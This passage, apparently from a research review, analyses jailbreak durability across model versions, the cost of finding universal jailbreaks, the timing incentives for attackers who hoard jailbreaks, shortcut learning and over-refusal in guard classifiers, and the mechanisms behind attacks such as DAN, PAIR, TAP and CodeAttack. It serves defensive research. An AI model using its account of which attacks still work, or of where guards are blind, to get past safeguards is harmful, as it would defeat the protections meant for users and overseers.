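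A prompt counted as reliable if the model failed to refuse it at least nine times in ten. The share of reliable prompts that stayed reliable was 75.0% between two models from the same pretraining run, 60.9% between models from separate runs on the same text, and 58.7% between models from separate runs on different text. So about four in ten reliable jailbreaks can stop being reliable just because the developer pretrains a new model from scratch. Other prompts become reliable on the new model, but nobody will have collected them yet.

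The strongest attack changed more often. The best of 91 handwritten templates remained the best in 67% of comparisons between models from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% between models from separate runs on the same text. However, the most effective tenth of prompts on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another run. An old collection therefore gives a fair idea of which attacks will be strong on a new model, but doesn't reliably identify the strongest.

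These models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots. The automatic judge also counted many refusals as answers, so the researchers corrected its average answer rate from 53% to 28% after checking a sample by hand. They found the same difference between pretraining runs when they labelled the responses from four models themselves.

### Old jailbreaks on the models of 2026

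The company 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and tests each new model against its catalogue. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of the catalogued jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The article also advertises a testing tool that 0DIN sells. It doesn't give the catalogue's size, so we can't calculate what share of the old jailbreaks still worked.

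The last count is also too low because the test stopped early, when the government order of June 2026 made Anthropic disable Fable 5. Still, a fall from 91 to 11 is large, and some of it is probably real improvement. Part of it may come from selection, because if 0DIN's catalogue consists mainly of attacks that researchers found on earlier models, some would fail on a new model by chance.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested two of these models and the later Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as successful if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

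| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Persuasion, one attempt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed attacks, including the role-play and encoding tricks of 2023, hardly ever worked in almost 47,000 attempts on each model. TAP, also from 2023, still succeeded on all three models. Persuasion almost disappeared with Fable 5 and came back with Fable 5.1. A developer who dropped persuasion examples after testing Fable 5 would have dropped them too early.

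Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model, which may explain part of the increase but probably not all of it, since TAP's success rate on requests about harming children fell from 10.2% to 5.5% between the two Fable models. Fable 5 also gave no reply to 44% of the persuasion and TAP prompts. Among the prompts each model answered, TAP's success rates were much closer, at 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%.

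Well-known attacks can even reduce the share of unsafe answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) applied a fixed set of attacks to a range of systems, which raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. But Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers to the attacks than to the same requests made plainly. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had behaved the same way. These models may have learned to treat the attacks' wording as a warning sign, or the wording may have made the requests harder to understand.

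#### The cheapest way in

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, looked for reusable jailbreaks in four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers split known jailbreaks into parts and wrote software that recombined them into new attacks. They ran several hundred thousand prompts on chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. They then estimated how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

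For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain, and $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

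Every weakness that FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence, partly because software that recombines known techniques is unlikely to discover an unknown one. But known techniques were still enough to break two leading models in July 2026. Some of the components came from public forums, where anybody could find them in about 15 minutes.

The UK AI Security Institute has measured the same kind of difference in working time. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by a member of its team, reports that the team broke one model in about 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break a model released six months later. The team still broke every model it tested, and its own attacks became more sophisticated as the defences improved.

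The time also depended on the topic. On a single model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes this gap to developers focusing on a few dangerous subjects. An exploit that no longer works for questions about viruses may still work for other harmful requests, so a developer who tests it only on the best-defended topic could retire it too soon.

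### Why old attack families are worth keeping

Removing an old attack from the training data because it hardly ever works on the current model could bring the weakness back in the next one. The attack may be failing only because the current model was trained on it. The next model may start from a new pretraining run, and refusals learned from newer attack families may not carry over to older ones. Attackers would find the weakness quickly, since trying a published jailbreak takes almost no effort.

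Attackers can also build new jailbreaks from the techniques in old families. FAR.AI's software produced hundreds of working jailbreaks for the two weaker models by combining existing techniques in new ways. A training set with only this year's combinations would leave out many others that attackers could make from the same techniques.

Old jailbreak techniques need to stay in the training data, but copies of the original prompts are a poor way to teach them. In the GPT-3.5 results, a safeguard tied to exact wording refused arithmetic and missed jailbreak prompts with a few typing errors. A developer can avoid both mistakes by keeping several reworded examples of each old jailbreak family and adding harmless prompts in a similar style.

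### Attacks that nobody has used yet

Collections also omit jailbreaks that attackers keep secret. Shen and colleagues found Discord users who asked others not to post certain prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One community of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites. These users were amateurs with nothing to sell, and a criminal group or an intelligence agency would have more reason for secrecy.

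Such a group might also save a jailbreak for a more capable model. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* describes this choice with a simple model. Let $D$ be the number of months the attacker waits and $h$ the jailbreak's half-life, the time after which it has an even chance of still working. The chance that it survives the delay is

$$2^{-D/h}.$$

Meanwhile, the value of a working jailbreak grows because the AI model behind the safeguards becomes more capable. Let $t$ be the number of months in which capability doubles. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of value, so a jailbreak worth 1 today is worth 2 after one doubling and 3 after two. The value of a jailbreak that still works is then $1 + D/t$, and the expected value of waiting is

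$$U(D) = 2^{-D/h}\left(1 + \frac{D}{t}\right).$$

To find the best delay, differentiate with respect to $D$:

$$U'(D) = 2^{-D/h}\left[\frac{1}{t} - \frac{\ln 2}{h}\left(1 + \frac{D}{t}\right)\right].$$

The first factor is never zero, so the expression in square brackets must be. Solving for $D$ gives

$$D^* = \frac{h}{\ln 2} - t,$$

or zero if this is negative, since nobody can wait a negative amount of time.

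The essay sets $t$ to 4.3 months, which is how long the length of tasks that AI can complete takes to double, according to the evaluation group METR. If $h$, the half-life of secret jailbreaks, is 6 months, the best delay is $6/0.693 - 4.3$, or about 4.4 months. The 6 months is an assumption because nobody has measured this half-life, and the best delay depends heavily on it.

| Assumed half-life | Best delay | Chance the jailbreak still works | Expected value compared with immediate use |
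|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | none | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

Waiting benefits an attacker only if the half-life is longer than about 3 months. With a half-life of 6 months, the gain from waiting is about a fifth, which an impatient attacker might not think is worth the risk. For comparison, the essay cites an estimate that secret software exploits survive for a median of about five years before somebody discovers and discloses the weakness. With a half-life that long, the formula gives a delay of almost seven years.

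The assumption about value matters just as much. If value doubled whenever capability did, the expected value would be $2^{D/t - D/h}$. An attacker would then use the jailbreak at once if $h$ were less than $t$, but would never use it if $h$ were greater, because its expected value would keep rising with delay. Real attackers have deadlines and competitors, so neither formula can predict when they will use a jailbreak.

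A constant half-life is also unrealistic. The old GPT-3.5 jailbreaks worked almost as well in June 2023 as in March, then mostly failed on the November version. An attacker who expects a major update next month has good reason to use a jailbreak now, even if the average half-life is long. In the model, each jailbreak is also used only once. An attacker who can use one quietly for months has less to gain by waiting, although each use gives the developer another chance to notice it.

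Even without exact delays, the argument suggests that public collections are likely to contain too few long-lasting jailbreaks. Attackers have reason to save a jailbreak they expect to work on future models, and to use or post it now if the next update will probably break it. A developer who used these collections to measure jailbreak survival would therefore underestimate how long the best ones last. According to the essay, some skilled groups may not be attacking chatbots yet, because current models are too weak for their purposes.

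A dated collection records a saved jailbreak as new when an attacker first uses it, even if it is years old. If the jailbreak is unfamiliar, the guard's detection rate may drop as abruptly as it would for a newly invented technique. Until attackers use the jailbreaks they have saved, the developer's tests cover only the attacks that people were willing to reveal.

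## Whether guard classifiers learn harmful intent or attack style

A jailbreak that attackers have held in reserve is new to a guard mainly in its exploit, because the payload is often an ordinary harmful request of a kind the guard already knows. A guard that recognised harmful intent could therefore catch many of these jailbreaks, and its training data would go stale slowly. One that recognised only the wording or format of past attacks would start missing jailbreaks as soon as attackers wrote differently. The two guards could still get the same score on an ordinary test.

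The ten-month test may have had this weakness, since its jailbreaks and harmless prompts came from different kinds of sources. If the jailbreaks are long templates and most of the harmless prompts are short questions, a classifier can separate the two by length alone. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but doesn't make a prompt harmful.

Classifiers can also learn single phrases as shortcuts. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) notes that typical attack phrases are common in the attacks in training datasets, while too few harmless examples contain similar words. Suppose a phrase occurs in 30% of attacks and 0.5% of harmless prompts. If half the training prompts are attacks, 98% of the training prompts with that phrase are attacks. On a service where one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, only about 6% of prompts with the phrase are attacks. A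 classifier that relies on the phrase will flag many harmless prompts and miss every attack that avoids it.

### Harmless questions in harmful phrasing

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested for shortcuts in classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, these classifiers were right more than 98% of the time. After training on one collection of harmful requests, they caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in two other collections. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually right more than 95% of the time on prompts from the same datasets it was trained on, so a high score on that test doesn't require recognizing harm.

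The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless questions. When GPT-4o rephrased a sample of the same questions, the classifiers flagged at most 17%. The classifiers had apparently learned the phrasing of requests in the harmful datasets.

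When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The classifiers were trained on only two datasets, with at most 500 prompts from each. A classifier trained on many datasets might rely less on the quirks of any one.

### Removing a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent processes, such as an email. Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17. Six of these contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label every prompt in those 11 correctly just by recognising which dataset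 it came from.

Fomin ran every prompt through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded 4,096 activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin then trained a logistic regression classifier with one weight for each activation. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin trained the classifier on 16 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this so that each of the 17 datasets was the test set once.

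The classifier's AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when each test dataset was excluded from training. The drop was about the same for Gemma-3-27B (0.999 to 0.920) and larger for two small Qwen models (0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829).

Part of this drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers. A score of 0.4 can mean something different for each classifier, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Accuracy on individual datasets is easier to interpret, although the two columns below use different samples of prompts.

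| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset also in training | Accuracy, dataset absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Half attacks, including jailbreaks | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% attacks, including jailbreaks | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% attacks | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% |

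The classifier flagged 17% of the ordinary office emails in the Enron dataset as attacks when that dataset was left out of training. A likely reason is that two of the other datasets consist largely or partly of emails with hidden malicious instructions, so email formatting in the training data was mostly a sign of an attack.

The share of attacks the classifier missed also varied widely. It caught 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench, though both are collections of harmful requests. On one dataset of injections into an agent's tools, it caught 98.9% with Llama's activations and none with those of the smallest Qwen model. An average over many held-out datasets is therefore a poor predictor of how a guard will do on the next one.

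Accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points on the five datasets with a reasonable mix of attacks and harmless prompts, so the gap doesn't depend on single-label datasets.

#### Which features marked the dataset

To find out what the classifier relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any given prompt. Ideally each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Fomin trained a classifier on these features and measured how much of each feature's weight survived the removal of a dataset. With $w_j$ for the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything and $w_j^{(-i)}$ for its weight without dataset $i$, the retention is

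$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.5 when one dataset is removed has a retention of at most 0.25. Fomin counted features with retention at or below 0.5 as shortcuts, which made shortcuts of 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 for Gemma. These counts depend heavily on the cutoff. Llama's share would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

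Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts barely distinguished attacks from harmless prompts and mainly indicated which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin's examples are email formatting, which indicates Enron, and code patterns, which indicate certain injection datasets. The other six were much more active on attacks, so they looked like real signs of an attack, but their weights depended on one dataset. One of them kept only 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset. The password-extraction dataset produced more shortcuts than any other.

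Datasets are also easy to tell apart. A separate classifier identified which of 18 sources a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

None of this proves that shortcuts cause the drop in accuracy. When Fomin deleted all 14 shortcuts from Llama's features, the average AUROC on mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points, because other features served the same purpose. Seven remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed overall accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from removing the 16 activation patterns that best revealed which dataset a prompt came from. This raised detection by 21 points on one set of malicious emails but lowered it by 34 on the injections into tools. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so a developer can't simply delete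 one and keep the other.

### The same request with and without an attack

Researchers can also separate intent from style by keeping the harmful request and changing only the exploit. Tehabsim and colleagues did this with MTK, a detector from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). Its designers built it without jailbreak samples so that it would work against every type of attack. It compares a prompt's path through the layers of the protected model with the paths of known harmless prompts and plain harmful requests.

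The researchers applied a published jailbreak, which adds a string of characters, to 850 harmful requests. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts, the MTK detector on Llama 3 caught 0.7% of the jailbreak prompts. It caught 96.9% when the researchers removed the string, so it could recognise the requests, but the attack's style hid them. On Mistral it caught more than 99% with or without the string, so the result also depends on the protected model.

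The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts in the style of the attack it had missed. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of eleven other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the targeted attack fell too, and the average for the other families fell from 47% to about 10%. Developers who update a guard for a new jailbreak therefore need to test it again on the old ones.

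### Trigger words in harmless prompts

Shortcuts also cause over-refusal. *InjecGuard* (2024) described prompt-injection guards that had learned to label inputs malicious based on single words such as "ignore". Guards from 2025 still have a milder form of the problem.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. It also measured the guards' F1 on six datasets that contain both harmful and harmless text.

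| Guard | Average F1 | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 70% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 80% | 32% |
| WildGuard 7B | 85% | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83% | 20% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 85% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 76% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78% | 5% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 36% | 2% |

Some guards raise few false alarms here because they flag few prompts of any kind, as ShieldGemma 27B's F1 suggests. Others have good detection but also react to alarming words in harmless prompts. On a separate set of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections, one Granite model flagged 2% of those with one trigger word and 11% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged none of those with one and 4% of those with three, though that 4% is only four prompts.

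How often a guard flags harmless prompts depends as much on the choice of prompts as on the choice of guard. Llama Guard 4 flagged 7% of the prompts in PHTest, but only 0.1% of the harmless prompts in *GuardrailAgent* (2026).

Lek and colleagues attribute shortcuts partly to the usual training method, in which a guard learns to predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Any feature that gives the right word is good enough. Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how probable the whole text $x$ would be under each label and compares the two:

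$$s(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe}).$$

The guard flags the text if $s(x)$ is positive. Because every word contributes to the score, a single alarming word should have less influence. When the researchers had the same model predict the verdict directly, it did worse on every dataset they compared. This supports their explanation, but the guard still flags one in eight PHTest prompts, and its average F1 is less than 0.1 points higher than WildGuard's.

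### Public prompts and newly written ones

Developers of ready-made guards rarely publish all their training data, so outsiders can't repeat Fomin's test on these guards, but they can write new prompts to test them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Most of the new prompts are requests presented as business, research or customer service.

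| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | −45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | −37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | −26.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | −9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | −6.5 |

Young suggests that the guards' training data may have included the public prompts, a problem called contamination. This is plausible because many of those prompts date from 2022 and 2023, and any developer could have collected them. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove it.

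By Young's totals, the public set also has a larger share of harmless prompts (500 of 1,300) than the new one (10 of 145). A program that called every prompt harmless would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of 32 points without any change in what it recognises. LlamaGuard-3-8B, which missed most harmful prompts in both sets, dropped by less than that.

Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of harmful public prompts but between 29% and 36% of the new ones, a drop that the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts doesn't explain. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set, so the mix accounts for most of its 6.5-point drop. But it also misclassified a third of all harmless prompts. Random guessing would do nearly as well, and its performance wouldn't drop on new prompts. Young recommends choosing guards by how little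 their performance drops, which would favour Granite-Guardian over Qwen3Guard even though it is the worse choice for known attacks.

The sample is large enough to show a difference of 57 points, but too small to show fine distinctions. Young puts the margin of error for the new prompts at about 8 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because all of the prompts come from one study and use a handful of styles that its researchers expected to succeed.

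The strongest rival explanation is that the labels don't match the guards' own policies. The new prompts include a plea for a late refund, a question about how a company would detect a disinformation campaign, and a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Many people would want a chatbot to answer these, yet in the categories Young gives them, nearly all the guards' errors count as missed attacks. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but a guard follows its developer's policy, which may not forbid helping with a refund. Some of the 57 points therefore reflect disagreement about what is harmful. Qwen3Guard-8B also did well on Sangfor's jailbreaks in classical Chinese, so unfamiliar prompts don't always defeat it.

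### Detectors that kept their accuracy

Other experiments found much smaller losses. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) removed one type of jailbreak at a time from the training data. The AUROC stayed very high, and the share of missed jailbreaks rose to only 8%. Classifiers still detected some of the removed types almost perfectly because similar types remained in training, much as network detectors trained on ordinary denial-of-service attacks caught distributed ones.

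*AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. After training only on plain harmful requests, the protected model rejected 96.4% of attacks. Adding two families of jailbreaks to the training data raised this to 96.6%.

Tehabsim and colleagues also trained a classifier on plain harmful requests and tested it on jailbreaks, with much worse results.

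| Detector | Absent from training | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionSwitch | All jailbreaks | 96% | 1.5% |
| Tehabsim and colleagues' classifier | All twelve jailbreak families tested | 40–71% | about 5% |
| The same classifier | All twelve jailbreak families tested | 19–42% | about 1% |
| Fomin's classifier | The dataset tested | 56% of jailbreaks | 3% |
| The same classifier | The dataset tested | 20% of jailbreaks | 0.4% |

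These studies used different attacks and different harmless prompts, so the rows aren't a ranking. AttentionSwitch changes the protected model instead of adding a guard, and can probably build on refusals the model has already learned. Its over-refusal rate was 10.3% in a separate test.

The false positive rate explains much of the disagreement. Tehabsim and colleagues' classifier had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.95, which would look like success in a study that reported nothing else. At a false positive rate of 1% it missed most attacks, as the network results predicted. Fomin's classifier caught almost twice as many jailbreaks as LlamaGuard at LlamaGuard's false positive rate of 3%, but fewer than half as many as PromptGuard 2 at 0.4%. (PromptGuard 2 may have had an advantage if its developer trained it on some of these public datasets.)

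Model size explains less. In Fomin's test, AUROC was 0.910 with Llama's 70-billion-parameter model and 0.912 with the 8-billion one, though the much smaller Qwen models did worse. Young concluded that small guards may generalise better, mainly because LlamaGuard's 1B version beat its 8B version. But the 1B version misclassified 36% of harmless prompts and the 8B version 3%, so the smaller one may just flag more prompts of every kind. Among the Qwen3Guard models that Lek and colleagues tested, the largest had the best F1 and the fewest false alarms on PHTest.

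More varied training data probably helps, but how much is uncertain. The first version of *GuardNet* (2026) scored an F1 of 0.46 on unseen data, so its developers added sources, languages and harmless prompts with the same structure as attacks. Such prompts remove a shortcut, since the structure no longer predicts the label. Still, Fomin's classifier was trained on 16 varied datasets and lost accuracy. Google's researchers had a similar result with classifiers for detecting cyber misuse, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) concludes that changes in the data remain a difficult problem, both for classifiers that use activations and for language models acting as guards.

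Asking a language model directly worked very well for Wang and colleagues, but it is less reliable when an attacker disguises the request. In Fomin's test, Llama-3.1-8B detected 86% of plain harmful requests, 60% of jailbreaks and 7% of instructions hidden in other material. It also flagged 4.4% of harmless prompts. Telling it to act as a security analyst raised detection of hidden instructions to 93%, but it then flagged 19% of the harmless prompts in that comparison.

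### Held-out datasets and held-out families

Leaving a dataset out of training keeps a guard from learning that collector's sources, formatting and choice of topics. Testing on it then shows whether the guard works on prompts that somebody else gathered, including harmless ones. This kind of test revealed the problem with office emails. But jailbreak techniques circulate widely, so the training data may still contain the techniques in the missing dataset. The test is also easier if the datasets have a common origin. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) trained a guard on WildGuardMix and found it reliable on WildJailbreak, but the research institute Allen AI released both datasets.

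A held-out-family test excludes a family of jailbreak techniques from the training data but usually takes its test examples from the same source. If all the jailbreaks come from one website, a guard can recognise the website's style in a family it wasn't trained on, so the test can overstate how well the guard handles new techniques. Holding out payloads instead tests whether a guard can handle new topics. The detector in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) lost little accuracy on harmful goals that were absent from its calibration data, which shows that it can handle new topics but not whether it can handle new exploits.

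Fomin also compared leaving out one dataset with leaving out every dataset in a category. Detection of plain harmful requests fell from 71% when one dataset was left out to 45% when the whole category was, because training on either AdvBench or HarmBench had helped the classifier detect requests from the other. For jailbreaks the difference was only one point, but the category consisted of two datasets, and others with jailbreaks apparently stayed in the training data. The result therefore doesn't show how well the classifier detects jailbreaks without training on any. For password extraction, removing the dataset removed the whole category, so the fall from 99.5% to 79.4% combines the effects of a new source and a new kind of attack.

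To estimate how well a guard will handle a new technique, a developer would have to remove an attack family from all the training data, then test on examples of that family from a source that was also absent from training. The harmless test prompts should come from an unfamiliar source too, and the developer should set the threshold using real traffic. Piet and colleagues came close to this with their two automated attack families. Both the techniques and the sources were new to the detector, and it missed most of the attacks.

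## Whether refusal training carries over to new attack families

One reason to expect refusals to generalise better than network detectors do is that a language model has to identify the request in a prompt before it can give the harmful answer. A guard classifier, by contrast, can often label the prompt correctly from its wording alone. A network detector trained without port scans can judge one only by features such as packet sizes and timings. An unfamiliar jailbreak still contains the harmful request, which the language model would usually refuse if someone made it plainly.

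*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, because the harmful intent stays the same while the wording changes the model's answer. The researchers train a model to respond to the disguised request as it responds to the plain one. They trained on 100 harmful requests reworded by the PAIR attack and tested on 100 other requests in the same format. The test measures whether the training carries over to new harmful requests, but it doesn't cover new attack techniques.

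*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) disguises harmful requests in more varied ways, such as role-play, added strings of text and long lists of harmless requests with a harmful one among them. Its test jailbreaks come from separate collections. The researchers keep only the training examples where the model refuses the plain request but answers the disguised one, so the training data depends on the current model, as public jailbreak collections do.

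*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two reasons to doubt that refusal training will carry over to new attack families, and *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) takes up both. One is competing objectives, where a jailbreak can set a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse harmful requests. The other is mismatched generalisation, where safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. For example, a model may learn to understand a cipher or a rare language from general text without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it.

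On this account, a more capable model can be easier to fool. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that CodeAttack, which hides a harmful request in a programming task, succeeded 35% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 69% on the 70-billion-parameter version.

If a model can refuse based on what a request means, developers can train it mainly on plain harmful requests, which hardly go stale. But if refusals work only for the forms of request that safety training covered, developers need new examples for every new kind of disguise.

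### Whether different jailbreaks work in the same way

Refusals should carry over more easily if different jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. Ball and colleagues looked for one by applying 26 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests on seven open models, the newest from 2024. For each type that worked well on a model, they recorded the model's activations at the end of the request, with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the difference:

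$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left[h(J_j(x)) - h(x)\right]$$

Here $h(x)$ stands for the activations in a middle layer for request $x$, $J_j(x)$ is the same request with a jailbreak of type $j$, and $D$ is the set of requests. The result, called a jailbreak vector, describes how type $j$ jailbreaks shift the activations.

The researchers then reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting the vector for one jailbreak type from the model's activations. If the types worked in unrelated ways, this should not stop jailbreaks of another type.

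They also computed a harm direction, the average difference in activations between harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them. The last column below shows the results after they removed this direction from the jailbreak vectors before subtracting those vectors.

| Model | Jailbreaks that still worked, random vector | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without the harm direction |
|---|---|---|---|
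| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 0% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85% | 3% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% | 14% | 35% |

A jailbreak vector derived from one type of jailbreak stopped most jailbreaks of other types as well as its own. Even the vector from GCG, whose added strings are often meaningless, stopped handwritten jailbreaks. On every model except MPT, removing the harm direction from the vectors made them much less effective. Most successful jailbreaks therefore seem to work partly by weakening the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. This can't be the whole explanation, because the jailbreaks that weakened the signal most weren't the ones that succeeded most often.

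Subtracting a random vector of the same size stopped between 15% and 43% of the jailbreaks, and pushing a model hard enough towards refusal might stop almost any jailbreak, regardless of how it works. The method also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by up to 2.8 points for the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 for the Llama models, and 16 for Qwen, where the vectors stopped nearly every jailbreak. The Llama results come from only two or three types of jailbreak, because few others worked on those models.

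Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their dataset contains 10,800 attempts, made by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. (Those combinations total 10,500, so the other 300 may be the unmodified requests.) They recorded which attempts succeeded on each of five open models, then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict success from the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

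Kirch and colleagues found that when the same jailbreak methods appeared in training and testing, probes that combined all layers were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. They then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn and tested probes on it. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and was mostly below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of the prompt.

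These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Ball and colleagues compared jailbroken requests with plain ones, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. A probe can't use a feature that all jailbreaks share to tell successes from failures, because the failures have it too.

The probes may also have learned to recognise the attack method. On Llama 3.1, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%, so the method is a good predictor of success, but recognising methods seen in training doesn't help with a new one. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features that their probes were too simple to find.

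Chua and colleagues provide evidence for a middle position. They build on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which found that a model has one internal signal for harm and another for refusal. Strengthening the harm signal can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while strengthening the refusal signal tends to make it refuse without changing whether it judges the instruction harmful. A jailbreak could interfere with either signal. Chua and colleagues measured both signals in successful jailbreaks from three attack families.

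| Attack | Harm signal, end of prompt | Refusal signal, end of prompt | Both signals, during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona without rules (DAN) | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Rewording (PAIR) | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Request hidden in code (CodeAttack) | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

All three attacks interfere with at least one signal, but in different ways. Training that restores the harm signal might stop PAIR but do little against persona attacks, where that signal is already strong. Under PAIR, the model complied even though its refusal signal was strong, which shows the limits of this kind of measurement. With only one attack per family, it's unclear whether other rewording or code attacks behave the same way.

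### Training on plain harmful requests

Evidence about mechanisms can't settle whether refusals carry over in practice. A more direct test is to train a model on some kinds of attack and measure whether it refuses others. *AttentionSwitch* comes close to the extreme case of training on no jailbreaks.

The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts how strongly selected attention heads contribute to its computation. If $o$ is a head's output at some point in the prompt, the method replaces it with

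$$\hat{o} = \alpha\,o, \qquad \alpha = 5^{\tanh(s)}.$$

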